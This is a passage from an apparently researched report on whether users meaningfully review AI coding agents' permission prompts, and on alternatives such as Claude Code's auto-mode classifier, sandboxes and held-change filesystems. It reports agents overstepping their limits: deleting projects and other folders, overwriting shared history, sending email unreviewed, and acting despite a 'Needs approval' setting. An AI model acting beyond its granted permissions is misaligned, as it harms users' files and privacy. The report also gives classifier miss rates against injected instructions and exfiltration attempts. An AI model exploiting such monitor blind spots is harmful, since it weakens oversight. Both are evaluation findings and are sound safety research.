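Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve "reflexively", though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would approve most of them too.

Suppose an agent shows 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. The table compares four reviewers, with average figures for the one who refuses at random.

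| Reviewer | Safe requests refused (of 9,990) | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 290 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 299.7 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. The two reviewers who approve 97% of requests look identical in the company's records, even though one stops all ten dangerous requests and the other lets through about 9.7 of them.

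The same point can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

If one in a thousand requests is dangerous, refusing all the dangerous ones instead of none lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate therefore mostly measures how often people refuse safe requests. But if people refuse 3% of requests and more than 3% are dangerous, they must be approving some dangerous ones. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the share of requests that are dangerous.

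Automated reviewers can approve most requests and still catch most overreach. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier behind auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions. It also stopped 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Both companies measured mistakes on safe actions separately from mistakes on dangerous ones, which is not possible with a single approval rate.

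Users refuse 3% of prompts, but not always because they noticed a danger. Claude Code lets a user attach a comment to "No" and then continues with that comment as guidance, so some refusals may only mean "do it another way". Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence of poor review. The 97% approval rate is consistent with that result but adds little to it. Anthropic could learn more from its records by comparing how often users refuse `npm test` with how often they refuse a command that uploads a file.

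### Plans that users reject

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a task, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. The company suggests that users examine plans more closely than individual prompts.

Users probably do reject plans more often than commands, but rejecting a plan is not much like refusing a command. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Someone who wants a different library, or wants the tests written first, would choose it without any thought of safety. Plans also appear mainly in a mode that users or their teams choose because they want to see proposals before any editing starts. Base rates matter too. If two plans in five have something worth changing and one command in a thousand is dangerous, an equally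 attentive user would reject far more plans than commands.

Still, a person who sends back two plans in five isn't approving them out of habit. The figure is good evidence that users still read at least some of what an agent displays. It suggests that they engage with a request when it is in ordinary language and concerns something they have an opinion about.

Users may not give permissions the same attention. The first option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, if auto mode is available. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, that option returns it to bypass mode instead, and the option's label includes a warning that there will be no further prompts. So a developer might spend ten minutes studying a plan to reorganise her code, then approve it with a keypress that also sets how much the agent may do without asking her.

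### How users avoid the prompts

Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude Code run some commands in the Bash shell without asking. About 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a Bash command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 62% includes both people who once saved a rule for `npm test` and people who never see a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran in isolated environments, where it considers bypass mode acceptable.

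Anthropic reports that 5% have rules allowing any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of those who had written a rule, about half of that group did, or 24% of all users.

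A rule for Python is so broad because Python runs whatever code it is given. The ending `:*` stands for any text, so the rule approves `python` followed by the name of any script, including one the agent has just written, or by a whole program typed on the same line. Either can delete a folder, read a private key or send a file to a server. Claude Code checks each part of a combined command, so the rule would not approve `python test.py && rm notes.txt`, where `rm` deletes a file. But it would approve `python test.py` even if `test.py` itself deleted `notes.txt`. Rules for Node, which runs JavaScript, have the same effect. Anthropic evidently considers such rules too risky for auto mode, which ignores them so that its classifier can review the commands. They apply again when the user returns to manual mode.

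The security firm UpGuard (2026) found many of the same rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files it collected from public GitHub projects. Rules allowing any Python command appeared in 14.5% of the files, and rules allowing any Node command in 14.4%. Another rule, found in 21.3%, allowed every use of `curl`, a program that transfers data to and from web addresses and can upload local files. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule blocking anything. Developers normally keep these settings files out of shared projects, so those who published them may be less careful than most, or just less experienced with git. UpGuard also counted files rather than people, so its percentages can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

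UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of security, and some surely do, but a settings file doesn't show whether a user understood the rule she approved. A developer may know exactly what `python:*` allows and accept the risk. But UpGuard also explains that Claude Code could itself offer a broad rule when someone kept approving similar commands, and a user who accepted the offer might have thought she was approving more runs of the same script.

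Users with technical expertise also grant broad permissions. In OpenAI's internal records, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with its prompts turned off.

### What experienced users do instead

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they let it approve every action automatically in more of their sessions, but they also interrupt it more often. The data come from a study by McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. The Decoder reports that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn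 is the work the agent does in response to one message.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. The study attributes the rise in automatic approval partly to growing trust and partly to people changing default settings that never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since they liked the agent enough to keep using it.

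An interruption at least suggests that someone was watching the agent. But Anthropic acknowledges in *How we contain Claude across products* that this kind of supervision works only if the user is technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going wrong. Nine percent of turns is also a small share, and an interruption rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because nobody knows how many turns needed to be interrupted.

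Independent records show a similar amount of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They responded to finished work with a correction, a rejection or a failure report after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code. These developers were early adopters working in public, and a language model classified their replies, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

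The corrections are further evidence that users pay attention to an agent's work. But like rejected plans, they mostly concern the quality of the work. They also come after the agent has acted. A developer can usually restore an edited file from the project's history, but she can't take back a file that the agent has already sent somewhere. Half of the Claude Code turns in these logs lasted about 20 seconds or less, which leaves little time to notice and stop an unexpected upload.

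### Harm in flagged sessions and public reports

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for actual harm by having a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged. It reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. For flagged sessions in auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the user saw a prompt for the harmful action and how often an earlier rule had let it through.

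*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws instead on 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had done damage. The paper also proposes a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

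To identify causes, the researchers analysed 100 reports by hand. They then had an agent label all 290, and they checked its work and refined the definitions as they went.

| Contributing cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Failure of the agent program's safeguards or policies | 218 |
| Mistake by the model | 168 |
| User review | 105 |
| *of which* automatic approval | 80 |
| *of which* uninformative prompt | 31 |

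One report can have several causes, so the three main categories add up to far more than 290. For example, an agent might misread a task and propose a destructive command that the program's filter fails to recognise, in a session where the user has turned off prompts. That event would count under all three categories. The two kinds of user-review problem also overlap, since their counts of 80 and 31 add up to 111 and the category has only 105 reports.

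The label "user review" is slightly misleading, because in 80 of the 105 reports the user had let the agent act without prompting, so there was no review. The other 25 involved prompts that gave users too little information. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex responded with a prompt containing a shell script full of error checks, and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the account can change. The researchers have no separate category for users who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading. Their analysis therefore covers missing and uninformative prompts, but provides almost no evidence about how often people ignore good ones.

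The researchers conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. This is plausible and fits some of the cases. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But a collection of failures can't show how many people turned off protection for the same reason and came to no harm.

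The reports can't give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from or how many similar accidents went unreported. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but the difference may reflect how many people use each agent or where they complain. The reports also can't establish whether bypass mode is more dangerous than answering prompts. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, but the two figures cover different agents and periods, and people may use bypass mode for safer work or in isolated environments. The similar percentages could therefore hide a large difference in risk in either direction.

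The sample is probably least informative about data leaving the machine. People report what they notice, and they are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a copied one, which looks the same as before. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks, a much smaller share than overwritten and deleted files. Security researchers reported the cases that the affected user never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials. A researcher also revealed Grok Build's uploads, after the collection ended.

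## What users say they understand and approve

Logs record which button a user pressed but not what she thought she was approving. Researchers can ask her, but people misremember what they did and tend to describe themselves as careful. In surveys, many people who use agents say they understand the agents and read their requests. When researchers compared such answers with what the same people then did, the two often didn't match.

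### What software practitioners reported

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the findings to design a survey. They found the interviewees through their professional network. Half worked in Sweden, 13 worked for large companies, and 14 used an AI assistant every day. The researchers recruited survey respondents through posts on Reddit, LinkedIn, Bluesky and Mastodon, and asked contacts to share the survey. They did not pay participants. They kept 115 responses from people who used agents. Eight respondents said they had not noticed agents asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about prompts.

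People who volunteer for such a survey may care more about permissions than most users do. The researchers also relied on respondents' own accounts and did not watch them work or test what they knew.

Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, 24.3% said they partly did, and one person said they did not. The interviewees were less confident, perhaps because they had to explain what they meant. Almost half described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another knew some machine learning but did not know what the code editor was doing "under the hood". A third said "you can't really perceive" the work of subagents, the helpers an agent starts to run tasks in parallel.

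Many of these people seem to have taken understanding an agent to mean being able to follow its visible work. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes, and 67.0% said they checked its logs or its reasoning trace, which is the agent's account of what it is doing. Such checks can reveal a bad edit but would probably have missed Grok Build's upload, because the upload didn't involve the model or change any files.

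Of the 115 respondents, 62.6% also expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 respondents must have expressed this doubt while also claiming full understanding. Someone can know how a tool works and still distrust its reports, so the two answers don't necessarily contradict each other. But a person who is unsure what the agent did understands less than informed consent would require.

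The next table shows how the 107 said they handled permission requests. They could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying they read requests carefully. Some of them may pay close attention only when a request looks risky, since 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

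The interviewees gave several reasons for reading prompts less. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another was concerned at first but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring", which sounds like habituation. A third, who had three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything". A deadline can make people skip even the first prompt of the day, before habituation or approval fatigue develops.

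### Why reading seems safe

Salerno and colleagues also asked which permissions people were more willing to grant and which they would never grant. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access was clearly bounded. But 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information.

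These preferences can conflict in an ordinary project folder. The folder is clearly bounded, and the agent needs only read-only access to open its files. But the folder may contain passwords, customer records or a client's code, and a cloud-based agent sends the contents of any file its model reads to the provider. A user who lets the agent read freely there may have allowed what most respondents said they would never allow.

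This is an inference from the figures, not a finding of the study. The researchers did not ask about a folder containing secrets, or whether respondents knew where a file's contents went. But largely the same people held both attitudes. Of the 107 respondents, 105 favoured read-only requests and 66 would never grant access to sensitive data, so at least 64 must have given both answers.

Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging a file but does not ensure that the contents stay private, and users can easily assume it does both.

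Some respondents may have avoided the conflict by deciding earlier what to let an agent see. One interviewee considered whether the data was suitable before asking the agent anything: "If it's something sensitive, of course, I just don't use it for that". Another thought about where code was sent and whether a company might train a model on it. A third was more comfortable when the employer hosted the model. This approach can work well if users know what is in the folder they share, but a developer new to a project may not know that an old configuration file contains a password.

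Permission prompts give users little chance to act on "never". Claude Code and Copilot CLI normally read files in the working folder without asking, so a user who would refuse to share a secrets file may not be asked, and would have to notice that the agent had opened it. Only 26.2% of respondents said they watched which files the agent read, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed.

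Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found a similar attitude among 20 computer science students who were new to delegating work to agents. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can handle files, email and shell commands. In one task, the agent searched a folder of receipts, financial aid records and other documents for a tuition deadline. In another, it wrote and sent an email to a professor. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 2.85 for the file search and 4.65 for the email.

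All 20 participants objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without letting them check it. One acknowledged telling it to send the message but still expected it to stop for a review. Sending an email plainly discloses information, but searching a folder looks private, even if the model doing the search runs on a company's servers. The researchers themselves had classed the search as a low privacy risk.

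Before the session, 14 of the 20 students said they were concerned about the privacy of their files or accounts, and several later disliked that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to the question. The documents were invented, so the students might have worried more about a search of their own folders.

In accounts collected in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), some people who had set up OpenClaw for themselves described the risk as what the agent could reach, more than what it might damage, and they decided what it could reach when they installed it. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files". Another wrote, "I'll use my local inference models for internal stuff only". Using local models this way makes most sense to someone who knows where a cloud model's input goes.

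These users decided about access at setup. A coding agent shows its folder-trust dialog at about the same point, but the dialog's only question is whether the folder is safe.

### What a broader group of people would share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited a broader group of 205 U.S. adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and removed two for invalid answers. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant. For each of 20 tasks, such as booking a trip or filing taxes, they saw which data the assistant would share with which tool if allowed. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

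Five of the 20 tasks included requests for data the task did not need. Wu and colleagues gave participants reason to be careful by asking about privacy first and warning on every permission question that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data.

Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. They also withheld sensitive data more often, refusing to share a Social Security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it. People over 55 chose "always share" less often than people under 25, and people who were more familiar with AI tools chose it more often than those who were less familiar.

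Participants' willingness to share data also depended on what they believed a task required. Wu and colleagues had asked them to select the data they thought the assistant would need. The table shows how often participants agreed to share, either once or always.

| | Participant thought the data was needed | Participant thought it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The task did need it | 89% | 67% |
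| The task did not need it | 78% | 38% |

Participants who thought the data was needed agreed to share it almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Wu and colleagues take the 78% figure for those who were wrong as a sign that many people believe an agent even when it is mistaken. These participants shared what they believed the task required, so they would not have seen themselves as careless. Users of coding agents are in a weaker position because they usually get no list of the files a task will need, and so have no specific belief about what is needed that could be corrected.

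Almost all participants (97.0%) agreed at least once to share something unnecessary. This is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers decided what was necessary, and much of the unnecessary data was harmless, such as the name of a workspace in a chat program. A person may also be happy to share more than a task requires. No data went anywhere, so participants risked nothing by agreeing.

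Wu and colleagues describe people's preferences as fairly consistent. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything within entertainment, and the same was true of smart-home devices. For shopping, finance and travel, the share was between 32% and 44%. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data, instead stresses how much preferences differ between people and between situations. Both descriptions fit because people are much more predictable about entertainment than about finance. A work folder has more in common with finance, so decisions about access to it are probably less predictable too.

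Agreement between participants is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because most answers were "yes". Wu and colleagues report that 69.7% of pairs had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. But two people who each said yes to 80% of requests at random would agree on 68% of them on average.

### Comparing answers with behaviour

Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if the same share of testers read carefully and made all the refusals, those careful readers would have refused only about 29% of the dangerous commands they saw.

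The gap between what users say they would approve and what they actually approve may partly reflect differences between the samples. The survey respondents were volunteers with an interest in the subject, while the testers were working for pay. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appears when researchers follow the same people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 17 of the 35 people who set standing rules later approved at least one action of a kind they had said the assistant should never take.

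*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) found a larger gap among 300 U.S. adults. Each participant wrote a message or post, for example a reply to a mother asking about work, and then compared it with an agent's version that disclosed something sensitive, such as confidential details of the job. The researchers pointed out the sensitive items only after this comparison, and then asked how harmful disclosing them would be.

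On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful, while the versions they accepted disclosed 55.0%. The 55.0% counts people who said both versions were good as accepting the agent's, and without them it is 38.4%. Some participants may have rated an item as harmful only because the researchers had drawn attention to it. The agent's drafts came from older models such as GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents leak, but it is still good evidence of how people review a text.

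| Study | What people said | What people did | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salerno and colleagues; Anthropic | 47.7% read requests carefully | Refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | No |
| Yan | An assistant should never do this | Approved 24 of 56 such actions | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Disclosing this would be harmful | Accepted versions disclosing 55.0% of such items | Yes |

Differences between tasks probably matter too. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers worked in a controlled environment on code that was not their own, so some respondents could have behaved like the testers there without having misdescribed their habits. The same explanation could apply to Yan's participants, who had no real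 money or messages at stake.

Users probably overestimate how well they understand, but this is hard to measure because Salerno and colleagues had no test of understanding to compare with the 73.0%. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues in which developers reviewed AI-written code differently from how they said they would. The older Android study is a closer parallel, because even people who said they had looked at an app's permissions did badly on a quiz about them.

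Experience may do little to correct overconfidence, because people often don't find out what they missed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail their users. The failures participants considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. Fewer participants had encountered exposure of sensitive information than any other failure. Such exposure may be rare, or it may happen without the user's knowledge, as Grok Build's uploads did.

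*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) reports a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants watched tasks that contained privacy or security attacks, and were as willing to delegate afterwards as before. One explanation the paper offers is that they did not realise an attack was taking place.

People may also read carefully and still miss the danger. Zhang and colleagues' participants had both drafts in front of them and gave reasons for their choice, so most had probably read them. Many gave reasons to do with tone or wording. Only 28.3% rejected the agent's version and mentioned privacy as a reason. Of all the participants, 63.7% said they would rather review the agent's messages than have it send them automatically, so many evidently thought such a review was useful, but when they reviewed the message they mostly considered whether it was well written.

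A coding agent's user can make the same mistake with a permission request if she checks whether a command will help with the task but not what data it exposes. She may have even less information than Zhang and colleagues' participants, who could see the sensitive words on the page. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described approving an action, after which the agent did something different from what they had expected. If a prompt shows only `npm test`, even a careful reader can't tell from it which files the tests will open or how much test output will go to the provider.

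## Whether other designs protect users better than asking them

A prompt is only one way to control an agent. A second model can review the agent's actions, or the operating system can block the agent's access to some files and network addresses. Michael and Roesner compared 21 systems that researchers proposed between 2024 and 2026 for giving users control over an agent's permissions. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the companies had adopted few of the researchers' ideas.

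### What researchers propose and what companies offer

More than half of the proposals try to spare users the work of setting permissions. Six let users give rules in ordinary language. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), for example, lets a user write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A model turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can check and change before it takes effect. In five other proposals, the user gives no rules and a model predicts suitable permissions from the task.

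Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce permissions without relying on a model's judgment, and eleven define the rules formally. None does both while requiring little work from the user.

The commercial agents rely much more on asking:

| Agent | What the user can set | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The user, but sometimes a model under "Needs approval" |
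| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, when the agent asks for it | The user |
| Codex | Prompts or automated review, for the whole session | The user, or a model if automated review is on |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No way to approve actions in advance | The user, each time |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | The agent |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked. They also found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session, and the session still had that permission if the user reopened it.

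Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly do. The survey compares designs and doesn't measure how well any of them protects people, so that evidence has to come from tests of particular systems.

### More informative prompts

A prompt to use an email tool often offers "Allow" and "Always allow". A user who picks "Always allow" to send a brochure also approves every later email, whatever its attachment or recipient. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. ConLeash describes each request by what the action reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. The user might allow emails to one recipient with attachments from one folder. Later requests within those limits go ahead, and any others trigger a new prompt. Users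 can also write bans that no later approval overrides, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

Sixteen people used both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt. They chose lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and participants gave it a higher median rating for informed consent (5 out of 5, compared with 4). The preferences and ratings are opinions, and the main results don't include a comprehension test or the share of risky requests that participants refused.

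ConLeash may still help people who don't read prompts, because a careless click on "Always allow" gives the agent less access than it would without ConLeash. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to dismiss prompts.

A folder-trust dialog could also be more specific. The example below is an illustration, with an invented provider and folder.

> **Illustration: a dialog for a folder that contains a secrets file**
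>
> **Let the agent work in `client-site`?**
>
> The agent can open the 212 files here without asking again. The contents of files it opens go to ExampleAI, which keeps them for 30 days. ExampleAI does not upload other files.
>
> `.env` appears to contain passwords.
>
> You can undo the agent's edits, but you cannot take back data it has sent.
>
> [Start without `.env`]   [Start with all files]   [Cancel]

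The dialog lists the files, the recipient and the retention period, and it separates what the user can undo from what she can't. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners cared about being able to undo an action and to work out afterwards what had happened. The program would have to make the dialog's statements true, for instance by saving earlier versions of edited files and by blocking access to `.env` for the commands the agent runs as well as for its file-reading tool.

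The sentence about other files matters most, because a company that showed this dialog and then uploaded the whole repository would have told its users something false.

Nobody appears to have tested a dialog like this one. More detailed prompts improved comprehension in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but Chrome's redesigned warning changed people's behavior far more than their understanding. Highlighting "Start without `.env`" would at least protect users who press Enter without reading. If the agent later needed a password, it could ask for it and explain why.

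### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the same action before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) |
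|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreach could be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and withholds the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't determine how the agent found it. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also reads shortened tool outputs and can look things up, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

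In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Ji and colleagues built 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the extent of the permission is not. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reuses those tasks and concludes that automated reviewers do better when the scope is explicit. So users of auto mode still have to express what they allow, but in their instructions instead of in answers to prompts.

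### Why auto mode became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and later extended it to every plan. The company argued that people approve almost everything, that paid testers had missed most of the dangerous commands, and that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tried. It also wanted agents to work longer without interruption. Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been more productive.

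One of those measures, the rate of serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions, was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity. But the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, 10 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, and the system flagged all 20. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

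At the time, users also chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions in content the agent read could make it do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so most of the protection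 came from the models rather than from auto mode.

These tests are good evidence that auto mode protects users better than prompts they approve without reading, but not that it protects them better than careful review. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually checks every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

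### Whose judgment it is

Auto mode can seem to replace the user's judgment with the vendor's. Anthropic writes the default list of what to block, and Michael and Roesner complain that automated reviewers in commercial agents give users little transparency or control.

A test by Li and colleagues shows what a general list can leave out. They replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and had identified 291 actions in them that went beyond what the developer had already authorised. Auto mode stopped 6 of these (2.1%), and ConLeash caught 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation, though Anthropic has since added a rule that blocks irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

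The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favoured their system. They also acknowledge that Anthropic did not design auto mode to track earlier consent. Auto mode judges whether an action is risky, not whether the user agreed to it.

Anthropic can reply that in many cases the user was pressing Enter without reading, so there was no judgment to replace. Users can also turn auto mode off or add their own rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can write "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions until she lifts the restriction. But Anthropic recommends a saved rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed, since the program may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation.

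The reply works well for experienced developers who know these options exist, but it is weaker for beginners, whose protection depends almost entirely on the defaults.

Another approach is to predict what each user would decide. Wu and colleagues trained a system on their participants' answers about sharing data. It predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly with no history from the user, and 85.1% overall, which still leaves about one in seven wrong. A system like this would also learn people's mistakes, and many of these participants had agreed to share data because they wrongly believed a task required it.

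### Sandboxes and restricted folders

A sandbox works even when nobody recognises an action as dangerous. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to restrict the shell commands the agent runs and any programs those commands start. By default, the commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Users can also block the commands from reading the home directory outside the current project, which would prevent a project's test script from reading private keys stored there.

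Anthropic sends the commands' network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy allows connections only to approved sites. It checks each site's name but does not decrypt the traffic, so it can limit where data goes but not which data goes to an approved site.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't cover the program's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks. To restrict those as well, a user can run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, a separate environment that holds only the files the user puts there. These take effort to set up, and strict limits can block legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 incident reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to the problem. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, which encouraged users to turn the sandbox off, and others left important files within the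 agent's reach.

### A filesystem that holds changes for review

The same paper proposes YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the user's real files. It holds all changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it saves a snapshot after each command so the agent can return to an earlier state. Its permission prompts also concern file access instead of commands. Suppose a build command runs a hidden script that tries to read the user's private login key. An ordinary prompt shows only the build command, but YoloFS prompts the user to allow or deny access to the key.

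The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own caught the problem in one task. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after each command, and it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the damage as normal. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder, and the agent assumed this was part of deployment. The real files were still intact because the user had not yet accepted the changes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to notice than in a large project.

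On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the number of times a user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, which uses a sandbox, also required 0.4 responses per task. A script answered the prompts, so these tests measure how often users would be interrupted, not how well they would review the changes at the end. Usage records suggest that people examine finished work, but a long list of changed files could bring back the fatigue that YoloFS is meant to reduce.

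Holding an agent's changes for review can't undo a disclosure, so YoloFS asks the user before a command reads a file outside the project. In the tests, however, work inside the project needed no permission. Unless the user added a rule, an agent could still read a client's password file in the project and send its contents to the model's provider.

### Uploads by the agent's own software

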